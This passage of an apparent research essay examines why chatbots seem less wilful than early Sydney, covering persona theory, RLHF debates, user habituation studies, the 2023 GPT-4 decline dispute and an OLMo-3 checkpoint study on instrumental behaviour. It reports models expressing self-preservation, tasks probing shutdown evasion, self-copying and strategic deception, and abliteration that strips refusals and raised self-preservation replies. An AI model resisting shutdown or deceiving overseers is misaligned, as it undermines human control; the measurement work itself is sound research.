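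They remain unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They don't think their account became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they expect that a much larger expansion would create more opportunity for goals to develop outside any character.

### Whether RLHF favours driven characters

If training selects which character a model plays, it might favor characters that pursue goals. Readers debated this in early 2023 under Paul Christiano's post about research on RLHF, a method he had helped develop. One commenter argued that developers mostly apply RLHF to characters that act towards goals, so it concentrates the model on simulating agency. The commenter thought this might explain why RLHF models in an Anthropic study had expressed a desire for self-preservation, since a character with goals has a reason to want to survive.

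Christiano replied that prompting a model to do something useful would have the same effect. A base model that continues web text already imitates people who pursue goals, because such people wrote the text. He also thought that supervised fine-tuning accounted for almost all of the differences the commenter had attributed to RLHF. Another participant added that a well-known account of how training narrows a model's replies was about text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on high-quality written examples without RLHF.

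Sam Marks, later the first author of Anthropic's essay, made the comparison more precise. In Marks's example, developers have a base model write many replies, label the ones that people like "GOOD", train the model on the labelled text, and then ask it for replies that start with that label. RLHF normally uses policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and this method does not. But people will tend to prefer the replies in which the base model happened to portray a capable, goal-directed speaker, so the new model will portray such a speaker too. Marks saw no reason to expect RLHF to do this more strongly.

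The commenter agreed that the argument also applied to supervised fine-tuning, and was more worried about RLHF mainly because developers were likely to use more of it. Unlike a prompt, which selects a character without changing the network, training changes the network and may improve its portrayal of some characters at the expense of others. In the formula for persistence, a prompt can change only how often each character appears, but training can also change how each one behaves.

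Another objection was that the Anthropic study found much the same answers about self-preservation in large models without RLHF. The debate therefore gives little reason to think RLHF favours driven characters more than other methods do. Marks's argument also assumes that raters can see the benefits of drive, but raters who judge single replies may never see what a character does after a failure.

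### A less human speaker

In a 2026 discussion, a user of base models said that, in their experience, these models have personas by default and training makes them impersonal. This reverses the usual view that training gives a neutral machine a personality. Another participant remembered GPT-J, an early open model, as an impersonal language machine whose text might contain many voices or none. The disagreement was partly about the meaning of words. A base model usually writes as a person when the text calls for one, but it has no single persona that it keeps returning to.

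Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested a related idea using Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript describes in words what one participant saw and did. In one experiment, participants press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and the participant in the published example wrongly marks "seaplane" as invented. A model that predicts people well should give such mistakes a reasonable probability.

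The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each human response. They summarised the differences with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The figures below show how much *worse* the post-trained models were at predicting the human responses.

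| Post-trained models | Average d |
|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Trained to reason step by step | 0.14 |
| Trained to process images | 0.07 |
| Qwen2, instructions | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, instructions | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5, instructions | 0.16 |

These effects are small, but the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap widened from one generation to the next, even as the base models improved. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The post-trained models' first choice also matched the human response less often. Overconfidence alone would not change how often that choice matched, so it cannot fully explain the gap.

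The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the loss came from human preferences. Further training also doesn't always have this effect. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection. It predicted people better than before fine-tuning, by an average d of 0.28, even on experiments not in its training data.

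The study seems to conflict with Anthropic's *persona selection model* article, a short companion to the essay, but the two cover different things. Binz and colleagues measured how well a model predicts people, while the article describes how an AI assistant behaves. It says that assistants behave like humans by default and that Anthropic would not know how to train one that did not. Marks and colleagues note, for instance, that Claude wrote of "our ancestors" when a user asked why humans crave sugar. A model could portray a rather human assistant and still be poor at predicting which logic puzzles a particular student will get wrong.

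If post-training does make the assistant's own manner less human, it could lower apparent intent without lowering goal-directedness. This is an inference, since Binz and colleagues measured neither. In conversation, people pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as being right or being liked. A model that portrays a human-like speaker will imitate some of these goals, and an observer who assumes it has them will predict its replies better. Sydney's replies about the *Avatar* film, for example, fit a speaker who hates to be wrong. If the speaker were less human, assuming such goals would no longer improve the observer's predictions, and apparent intent would fall.

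Everitt and colleagues' tower-building score, by contrast, concerns only the goal in the prompt. A model that no longer imitates wounded pride could measure its blocks as carefully as before. The effect on persistence is harder to predict, because pride can make people argue about a date but also try again after a failure.

### Testing the view

If training has mainly changed which character is the default, prompts should bring the missing behaviour back. In the invented example, persistence fell from 31 to 11 per cent because stubborn speakers became rare. It would have fallen just as far if stubborn speakers had stayed as common but tried again only 14 per cent of the time instead of 80. A researcher could tell the two cases apart with a prompt that makes the model portray a stubborn speaker 90 per cent of the time. The model would then persist in 73 per cent of cases if only the mixture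 had changed, and in 14 per cent if stubborn speakers had become less persistent.

ChatGPT asked many more follow-up questions when Shaikh and colleagues told it to, which fits this prediction, though the result concerns initiative and not persistence. The converse test is whether prompts can get agentic work out of a base model, and it requires longer tasks. In either test, the researcher should judge the model by its attempts, since a model playing a stubborn character could easily say it will never give up and still stop trying.

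Describing a character to a model also does not guarantee an accurate portrayal. Binz and colleagues gave models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. These facts barely changed the accuracy of the models' predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02), and they helped base models no more than post-trained ones. Such facts may be of little use in predicting which key a person will press. A prompt that describes a character's aims could work better.

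The view also predicts that the strength of the behaviour will vary with the character. If one network plays a bailiff, a nervous trainee and the default assistant, each facing the same locked door, the number of attempts should differ in ways that people could guess beforehand. Researchers could test the view further with a training experiment similar to the work on insecure code. They would train one copy of a model to give up after a single failure without being told to, and another to give up only when the user asks for a single attempt. If training changes the character, the first copy should become more passive in unrelated tasks and the second should not.

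The view would be hard to defend if a set of prompts made a base model persistent but none of them, in any format, had the same effect on its post-trained version. It would also be hard to defend if one unrequested goal kept appearing in every character, including those with no reason to have it. A reader of *the void* observed that people carry needs from one role to the next, and language models seem to lack anything similar. The coin experiment might be weak evidence of a preference that does not depend on the character, although leakage from the Assistant would also explain it.

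Marks and colleagues suggest that the network makes some unhuman errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, because it lacks the ability to portray the Assistant well. That second explanation is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the theory, since almost any behaviour could fit some character with enough allowances for leaks and poor portrayal. To guard against this, researchers would have to write down the characters, and how they expect each one to respond to an obstacle, before they see the transcripts.

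## The view that users have grown accustomed to the behaviour

The earlier views all assume that training changed how language models behave. A fourth view is that much of the change was in the people who use them. In February 2023 few people had ever quarrelled with a chatbot, and many who read Sydney's replies thought it had a will of its own. Someone who has talked to chatbots every day since then might find the same replies unremarkable. So a model could seem to have lost its intent even if its replies had not changed.

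This explanation is tempting because it fits any complaint that a model has changed, since the user may have changed instead. Testing it requires measuring the same people over time and measuring models in ways that don't depend on anyone's impressions.

### How an observer can change

One change is habituation, in which people react less strongly, for example with less surprise, to a behaviour they have seen repeatedly. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of socially isolated college students who had a robot pet at home, describes novelty as part of a person's encounter with a technology, not a property of the technology. The same system can therefore be new to one person and familiar to another. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts*, a collection of advice from researchers who study how people interact with robots, adds that the effect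 of novelty depends on people's earlier experience with robots and on what they have seen in popular media. Novelty can also lead people to expect too much of a robot and then be disappointed.

Users also learn to recognise patterns, which gives them information as well as making them lose interest. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, describes this happening with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Some of its summaries at first struck him as intelligent and dense with information, but he then decided that most of the content was "AI slop" (worthless machine-written text). "[M]y slop-recognition function has adjusted and the effect is gone", he wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog that March. Ruthenis thought his first impression had been wrong and did not claim that the reports had got worse.

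He had a broader explanation for such mistakes. A pleasant personality makes a model feel smarter, and readers choose the interpretation that makes its output sensible. In his words, "you impute the coherent personality to the LLM". Readers could impute intent in the same way. A reader who looks for a motive behind an odd reply will often find one, but the motive becomes less convincing once the reader learns that the model gives everybody the same reply.

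Users' growing familiarity with a model shouldn't affect its apparent intent if an observer measures that intent by how accurately a supposed goal predicts the model's behaviour. If the goal and the method of predicting from it stay fixed, a transcript from 2023 gets the same score in 2026, even if its reader has become bored. But most claims about Sydney and ChatGPT rest on impressions, which boredom can change.

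Memory is a third source of error, because people mostly remember the striking cases. Suppose an old chatbot and a new one both turn hostile in 1 conversation out of 500. Among 100,000 conversations with the old one, about 200 turn hostile, and newspapers print the ten worst. Years later, a user compares those ten with their own last 50 conversations with the new chatbot. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 50 was hostile, so the new chatbot will probably seem much tamer, even though both turn hostile equally often. People do much the same when they compare the famous Sydney transcripts with their own everyday conversations.

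### Repeated use of the same system

Researchers saw enthusiasm for chatbots fade well before ChatGPT. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, of Tilburg University, had more than a hundred people, mostly students, talk every other day for three weeks to Mitsuku, a four-time winner of the Loebner Prize for the best social chatbot. The researchers told van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, that participants were impressed at first by its humour and knowledge, but grew less enthusiastic with each conversation and were mostly disappointed after a few. Participants noticed that Mitsuku repeated itself and barely remembered earlier chats.

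Those complaints were about real properties of Mitsuku that users would have missed in a single conversation. A limited stock of replies can seem varied for ten minutes but not for three weeks. So when experienced users rate a chatbot lower than new users do, the experienced users may be the better judges.

How quickly the novelty wears off is unclear. In *Connect With Me*, people used a chatbot daily for two weeks, and their average session fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last. Most of that drop came by the third day, and session length changed little afterwards. In *Social Robots in Applied Settings*, university students generally rated a robot tutor highest in the first of three sessions, lowest in the second and in between in the third. Fading novelty would not explain the recovery, and the researchers suspected that students' motivation also varied over the semester.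 *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* warns that nobody has clearly defined how long such a "honeymoon period" lasts. Even its own study, with ten sessions over five weeks, might have been too short to see the end of it.

The best evidence on modern language models comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions of the model. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

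In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one version of the model for the whole trial. After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful they found it.

In the first session, participants with a warm version rated it 11 points more engaging than participants with a cold version rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by an average of 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. The versions stayed the same, so the change must have come from the participants or from what they chose to talk about.

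The results fit habituation to a warm manner, but familiarity did not dull every response, since people came to like a cold manner better with time. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions at the start, and that did not change significantly over the month. Participants seem to have grown used to a style without revising their view of how useful it was. Kirk and colleagues also varied the subject, having some participants discuss personal and emotional matters and others British politics. The emotional conversations were more engaging at first, but they lost this advantage over the month, and their helpfulness ratings also declined.

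People also vary widely around the average. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each participant liked the model and how sad they felt when conversations ended, a measure of attachment. Both rose for 45 per cent of participants and both fell for 18 per cent. Another 23 per cent grew more attached while liking the model less, and the remaining 14 per cent liked it more without growing more attached. If reactions to wilful behaviour vary this much, some long-standing users of a chatbot would think it had become less lively and others would think it had become more so.

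Preference training may also contribute to habituation. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences after single interactions, when a warm manner appeals most. Training on those preferences would favour qualities that please people at first but not for long. If a user finds a model less lively after a month, only their own reaction may have changed, but the training could have made that reaction more likely.

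### Seeing more of a mind with use

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about whether ChatGPT was conscious and whether it had other mental states, such as the ability to make plans. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. If familiarity made chatbots look less like agents, we would expect heavy users to see less of a mind in them.

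Use may not have caused the belief. People who already see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy it more and so use it more. Or some other trait may cause both. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people with a greater desire for social contact tended to treat the chatbot as more human, and such people might also talk to chatbots more often. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

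The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids this problem because it assigned people to warm or cold models at random. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm model rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious than people who had used a cold one, and scored 5 points higher on believing that it really is conscious. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Their difference in belief was under 1 point and could easily have been chance. The effect on belief appeared only after repeated conversations, which is the opposite of what habituation would predict. Participants in the main trial answered the consciousness questions only at the end, so the result compares groups and doesn't show that any one person's belief rose.

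Public opinion also moved in this direction. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, such as "AI is a friend" or "AI is a library". They scored how human each metaphor made AI sound by replacing "AI" with a blank and having a language model estimate which pronoun belonged there:

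A = log( P(he or she) / P(it) )

If the model gives "he" or "she" a combined probability of 0.6 in "___ is a teacher", and "it" a probability of 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the corresponding probabilities in "___ is a library" are 0.01 and 0.5, the score is about −3.9. A positive score means the metaphor likens AI to a person. Over the period, the metaphors' human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and their warmth, which Cheng and colleagues measured separately, by 41 per cent.

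They recruited about a thousand people in each month of data collection rather than following one group, so the study can't show whether any individual grew used to AI. Long-time users might have become bored while millions of other people were trying chatbots for the first time. The products had also changed, at least in their social manner. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each model's relationship-seeking behaviour from 1 to 10. The scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. GPT-4.1 may have its own biases as a judge, but it applied the same written standard to old and new models, so growing familiarity can't explain the rise. Some of the shift in the public's metaphors may therefore be an accurate response to warmer chatbots.

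Attributing a mind to a model is also different from attributing a will to it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* found that people more readily credited a model with traits related to intelligence, such as memory, than with experiences such as happiness, and it describes judgements of consciousness as a blend of the two. A person could believe that a chatbot has feelings while finding it entirely obedient. These studies are good evidence against a general loss of sensitivity to signs of a mind, but they are compatible with a narrower habituation, in which people stop being startled when a chatbot argues with them or refuses a request.

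### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Complaints that a particular model has got worse offer a more direct test, because researchers can sometimes check whether it has. In mid-2023 many users thought that GPT-4 had declined since its release in March. In July, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws. He also objected that OpenAI did not document its changes to its models, which left outsiders with little to check such impressions against.

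That month Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked whether numbers such as 17077 were prime. Telling the March version of GPT-4 to reason step by step made it work through the four steps of checking for divisors and raised its accuracy by 24.4 per cent. In June the same instruction made almost no difference. For GPT-3.5, the instruction gave no benefit in March but raised accuracy by 15.8 per cent in June. Futurism's *Model Behavior* treated the study as strong evidence against the idea that users were only noticing old faults.

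Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought that people had misread the study. As TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains, they found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". An idealised pair of models shows why this matters:

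| Numbers tested | Score of a model that always answers "prime" | Score of a model that always answers "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% |
| Both sets together | 50% | 50% |

Neither model can recognise a prime, but a test made up only of primes would show a sharp fall in accuracy from one to the other. On such a test, a model scores higher simply by answering "prime" more often. The decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is doubtful for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the models were guessing the answer and only appeared to calculate it.

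Results on the other tests were also mixed. Both models declined on the coding test, which, as *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* notes, checked whether their code ran but not whether it did its job. Both improved slightly on visual puzzles. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, called it very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

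In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) distinguish capability from behaviour. They argue that a chatbot gets its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas later fine-tuning can change how it behaves. In slides from October 2023, they reported no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but said that it responded differently to certain prompts and that users needed slightly different ones to get the same results. Like Lambert's idea of elicitation, their distinction suits the light training recipes of that period better than later ones.

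In this case the model had changed, and a user whose favourite prompt had stopped working was right to say so, even if a new prompt would have brought the old result back. But the study tested models, not users, so it can't show how many complaints came from that change and how many from fading novelty. Futurism's inference went too far, because a model can change while its users also become harder to impress. None of these tests measured whether GPT-4 pursued aims of its own or kept trying after a setback, so their only relevance to agency is as a warning that people had spoken of "GPT-4" as one model when the name covered at least two.

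### Separating the model from the observer

The surest way to rule out habituation is to measure models without relying on people's impressions. Shaikh and colleagues, for example, scored every checkpoint of their Mistral model in the same way. Habituation can't explain the changes they found, or any other difference between two checkpoints measured by a fixed procedure. It remains a serious rival explanation when the evidence is someone's sense that chatbots used to have more spirit. Three kinds of test can help in such cases.

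The most direct way to test this view is to freeze the model and have the same people rate it repeatedly, as Kirk and colleagues did. The researcher has to fix the model's weights, its hidden instructions, the settings that control how randomly it chooses words, and any tools or search results it receives. The dispute over GPT-4 showed that keeping the same model name is not enough. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some participants' models could also draw on their earlier conversations, so the model's input changed from day to day. This made no measurable difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model, but it could matter more for persistence, since a model with access to an old dispute might take it up again.

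Users also change what they write. Someone who learns that a chatbot drops an argument when told to may stop arguing, and would then no longer see stubborn replies even if the model would still produce them. To rule this out, a researcher can send the frozen model the same scripted messages in each session and ask people only to rate its replies.

A second test compares experienced users with new ones. Suppose people who first try a chatbot in January rate how strongly it seems to have a will, and give it an average of 7 out of 10. In December the same people give it 4, while people trying it for the first time give it 6. The new users have had no chance to get used to the chatbot, so the drop from 7 to 6 is an estimate of how much the chatbot itself changed. That accounts for 1 point of the 3-point fall in the January users' rating, and the other 2 come from their experience with it.

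The estimate assumes that December's newcomers resemble January's, which is doubtful. By December they may have used other chatbots or read a good deal about them, so some of their surprise could have faded before they started. The researcher can check this by keeping a copy of the January version and having new groups of veterans and newcomers rate one version each in December, without knowing which:

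| Average rating in December | January version | December version |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 7 | 6 |
| Veterans | 5 | 4 |

In this table, the newer version scores 1 point lower with both groups, and veterans' scores are 2 points lower than newcomers' for both versions, which confirms the first estimate. If newcomers had also given the January version a 6, they would have seen no change in the chatbot, and the drop since January would reflect what newcomers had already heard or used by December.

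People who stop using a chatbot can also distort the comparison. Suppose half of January's users rated the chatbot 9 and the other half 5, again an average of 7. If those who rated it 9 leave once they have satisfied their curiosity, the average falls to 5, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the remaining users' December ratings with their own January ratings avoids this problem, though the people who stay may still be unusual. Kirk and colleagues kept 89 per cent of their participants to the end of the month, but a year-long study would probably lose many more.

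At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend some extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds that they did so were twice as high after a month of use as after one conversation. This is an imperfect comparison between experienced users and newcomers, because the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The single-conversation group had also last used the model a month earlier, so its members were not new to it when they decided.

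The third test, blind rating of old transcripts, works even when the old model is no longer available. The researcher mixes old and new transcripts, removes names and dates, and asks people to score them for apparent intent, persistence and initiative. Today's raters may be harder to impress than those of 2023, but they apply the same standards to both sets. If the old transcripts still score higher, the models have probably changed. If the two sets score the same, and people in 2023 rated the old transcripts much higher than today's raters do, the raters' standards have probably changed.

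Choosing the transcripts is the difficult part. The published Sydney conversations are among the strangest that users had, so a fair comparison would use the strangest conversations from a newer model, or random samples of both models' logs. Raters may also recognise Sydney by its emoji and repetitive phrasing. Rewriting the text in a neutral style would hide its source, but might remove some of what made it seem wilful.

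Nostalgebraist's impression that assistants have become less coherent is based on an informal comparison of old and new models. A reader who knows which model wrote each sample may find the decline they expect. But habituation doesn't obviously explain this impression, because familiarity usually makes a character seem more predictable. Blind raters could test the impression by reading several replies from one assistant and guessing how it would respond to a new situation. If they guess less accurately for newer assistants, the models themselves have become less coherent.

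## Which training stage changes the behaviour

Scoring two models by the same fixed procedure rules out habituation, but it doesn't show which part of their training made them different. A comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot is especially hard to interpret, and observers have attributed differences to RLHF that it could not have caused. Comparing successive checkpoints of one model gives clearer evidence.

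### What else differs between a base model and a chatbot

Suppose a base model tries again after a failed search in 40 per cent of cases, and the chatbot made from it does so in 20 per cent. The difference is the sum of the changes at each stage:

chatbot − base = change in SFT + change in preference training + change in RLVR

SFT could account for the whole fall of 20 points. It could also have lowered the figure by 30 points before preference training raised it by 10. In that case preference training would have made the model more persistent, although the comparison suggests the opposite. Shaikh and colleagues avoided this problem in their grounding experiments by testing SFT and preference training separately.

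The stages are less distinct than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its family of open models of that name. During SFT, the reasoning models learned to imitate replies from other companies' reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. R1 had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT could pass on habits that R1 had learned that way.

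Olmo 3's developers also deliberately added instructions with replies and examples of step-by-step reasoning late in the base models' pretraining. In a trial, a base model trained on this material averaged 50.7 on their tests, compared with 48.8 for one trained without it. A comparison between a recent base model and a chatbot therefore does not capture whatever the base model had already learned about assistants.

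Chatbots and base models can also behave differently because their prompts are formatted differently. A chatbot's prompt uses a chat template, while a base model's is usually plain text. When Ettinger and colleagues included the template's special markers in the late stage of text-prediction training, the models wrote those markers into their answers. They scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.43 for models trained without the markers and 46.02 for models trained with ordinary text in their place. The main problem was that the scoring software could no longer read the answers, so the models could probably still do the arithmetic. For coding agents built on base models, the program around the model may also have to change, which adds another difference.

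Small changes of wording can matter as much. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about one simple sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The model answered no every time to "Is 2 + 5 = 7?" but never when the question put brackets around 2+5. Murray and colleagues also repeated their search for odd behaviour in Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, and the failures were much rarer. A model may therefore behave differently on a company's website than when a researcher uses it without those instructions.

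The last common difference is how the software chooses words. It can draw them at random according to the model's probabilities, or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose a model can open its reply to a vague request with either a question or a direct answer, and training raises the chance of a question from 45 to 55 per cent. Questions become somewhat more common with random draws, but with greedy decoding every reply to that request changes from a direct answer to a question.

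### Text-davinci-002 and the edited Gemma 4

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave the same few answers, such as 97 when a user asked for a random number. Janus called this "mode collapse" and blamed RLHF. OpenAI later released some details of the training, which showed that the model had learned by imitating highly rated examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF therefore could not have narrowed its answers.

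Human judgement did influence the model, but only through the examples it imitated, which people had rated. The correction means that narrow output is not in itself a sign of RLHF. RLHF may still narrow other models, since Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after SFT. One participant in a later discussion proposed comparing the model with its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. If reinforcement learning were the main cause, the successor should have been strikingly less varied. The participant thought it more likely that too much fine-tuning of any kind narrows output.

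Selta makes a similar mistake in a 2026 study of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. He or she compared Gemma 4 31B-IT with an "abliterated" copy and concluded that the same architecture represents itself very differently depending on whether it has had RLHF. Abliteration removes refusals from a model that has already been trained. It involves finding a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, then changing the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

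The unedited model, which Selta calls "base", is instruction-tuned, as the letters IT in its name indicate. The edited copy was made from the same weights, so both have had the same post-training, including any RLHF. Comparing them can show what the edit did, but finding out what RLHF did would require a Gemma checkpoint from before RLHF.

Abliteration can change more than a model's refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had the original and abliterated versions of two other models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, predict whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. No model refused to make any of the 21,600 predictions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Yet the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The edit also made Gemma slightly less confident and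 Qwen more confident. The differences Selta found might therefore have nothing to do with refusals, let alone RLHF.

The abliterated Gemma also had a formatting problem, an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard a run and repeat it with the original template.

In similar work, *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* found that removing the refusal direction from Gemma-3-27B-it made the model affirm its own preservation in more replies. The paper more cautiously attributes the usual suppression of such replies to post-training in general, not to RLHF. Even that attribution may be too strong for the assistant axis, the other direction the paper tested, because base models already have a version of it.

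### OLMo-3 from one checkpoint to the next

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tests one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 checkpoints. The first comes after SFT, the next after DPO, and the other 14 during and at the end of RLVR. The researchers gave each checkpoint the same 76 tasks with the same system prompt and greedy decoding, which removes most of the differences described above. They did not test the base model, so they cannot tell whether SFT raised or lowered the behaviour.

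The tasks come from InstrumentalEval, a test of whether a model seeks power or survival as a means to some other end. They cover six kinds of behaviour:

- evading shutdown
- hacking computer systems
- making copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- appearing aligned for strategic reasons
- deceiving people

In one task, the model helps organise a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, and must explain how it would deal with them, including through steps that people might not notice at once. In another, it manages a small team in which one person falls ill, and must report to a boss who may replace the model if the project seems likely to fail.

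GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour in question. Replies that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The table gives the results for eight of the checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental replies (of 76) | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.00% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.16% | 28–49% |
| RLVR, step 50 | 29 | 38.16% | 28–50% |
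| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.05% | 34–58% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 24 | 31.58% | 22–43% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.37% | 13–32% |
| RLVR, step 1375 | 13 | 17.11% | 9–25% |
| End of RLVR | 9 | 11.84% | 5–20% |

The rate rose by 13 points during DPO and then fell by 26 during RLVR. Someone who had only the SFT and final checkpoints would see only the net 13-point drop.

The rate is only loosely related to agency as defined here. The conference prompt comes close to instructing the model to be secretive, so a secretive reply is partly obedience and only weak evidence of apparent intent. The tasks also require only a description of what the model would do, so they do not test persistence.

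### How certain the changes are

The model gave ten more instrumental replies after DPO than after SFT. Every checkpoint had the same tasks, so the verdicts can be compared task by task. Between SFT and DPO, the verdict changed to instrumental on 18 tasks, changed away from instrumental on 8, and stayed the same on the other 50.

If DPO had no overall effect, each of the 26 changed tasks would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, would then happen about 8 times in 100. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for two other checkpoints.

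| Compared with SFT | Became instrumental | Stopped being instrumental | Net change | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 18 | 8 | +10 | 8% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 22 | 6 | +16 | 0.4% |
| End of RLVR | 3 | 13 | −10 | 2% |

The change after DPO has a rough 95 per cent margin of ten tasks either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the measured one. The fall from SFT to the end of RLVR is also ten tasks, but its margin is only about seven or eight because fewer verdicts changed. The researchers tested that fall using the scores instead of the verdicts and also found it unlikely to be due to chance. However, the p-values in their abstract (0.015 and 0.03) differ from those in their text (0.009 and 0.02).

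The peak at step 200 is less secure than its 0.4 per cent suggests, because it stands out only as the highest of many checkpoints. The rates at steps 175 and 275 were 34 and 38 per cent, and every other rate from DPO to step 450, apart from the peak, was between 34 and 41 per cent. The rate may have risen during DPO, stayed level for several hundred steps of RLVR and then fallen, with one unusually high reading at step 200.

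The clearest change is a drop of 20 tasks between DPO and the end of RLVR. The researchers don't report how the individual verdicts changed between those two checkpoints, but even under the least favourable pattern of changes, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 times.

These calculations treat GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and the check on them is weak. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same replies. Its verdicts matched GPT-4o's 75 per cent of the time after SFT, 55 per cent at step 200 and 88 per cent at the end. The researchers suggest that the final replies were easier to classify consistently.

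Agreement may instead have improved only because GPT-4o found fewer instrumental replies. After SFT, GPT-4o judged 57 replies not to be instrumental, and the two judges agreed on 57. At the end, both numbers were 67. The two numbers are within three of each other at all 16 checkpoints, as they would be if Gemini called almost nothing instrumental at any stage. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score both after SFT and at the end, as it would if Gemini had scored nearly every reply 0. If Gemini did score the replies this way, its scores support neither the rise nor the fall.

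OLMo-3-7B-Think reasons before it answers, and the researchers cut off each response after 1,024 tokens, so GPT-4o had no final answer to judge when the reasoning ran longer than that. If the reasoning grew longer or changed its order during RLVR, the rate could have changed even if the final answers did not.

The larger OLMo-3-32B-Think gave similar results after the first and last stages. Its rate fell from 35.53 per cent after SFT to 22.37 per cent after RLVR, again a net change of ten tasks, with 17 verdicts changing one way and 7 the other. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6 times in 100. The researchers did not test the 32B model after DPO, so it is unknown whether its rate also rose before it fell.

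### What OLMo-3's preference training contained

For each prompt in OLMo-3-7B-Think's DPO data, the developers took one reply from Qwen3 32B and another from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and trained the model to prefer the larger model's reply. People did not choose the preferred replies, so the rise in the instrumental rate after DPO does not support the view that human feedback makes models more goal-directed. If DPO caused the rise, it did so through the contrast between a strong model's replies and a weak one's. A strong model's reasoning probably contains more strategy of every kind, which could include the kind that GPT-4o flagged.

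The effect also depended on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, not just on the preferred text. Ettinger and colleagues found that training their SFT model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but training it on the same kind of text paired with worse replies improved it.

The rate rose during DPO, even though about 12,000 of the prompts in that stage, or 6 per cent, came from safety collections. It fell during RLVR, for which the developers list mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, but no separate safety category.

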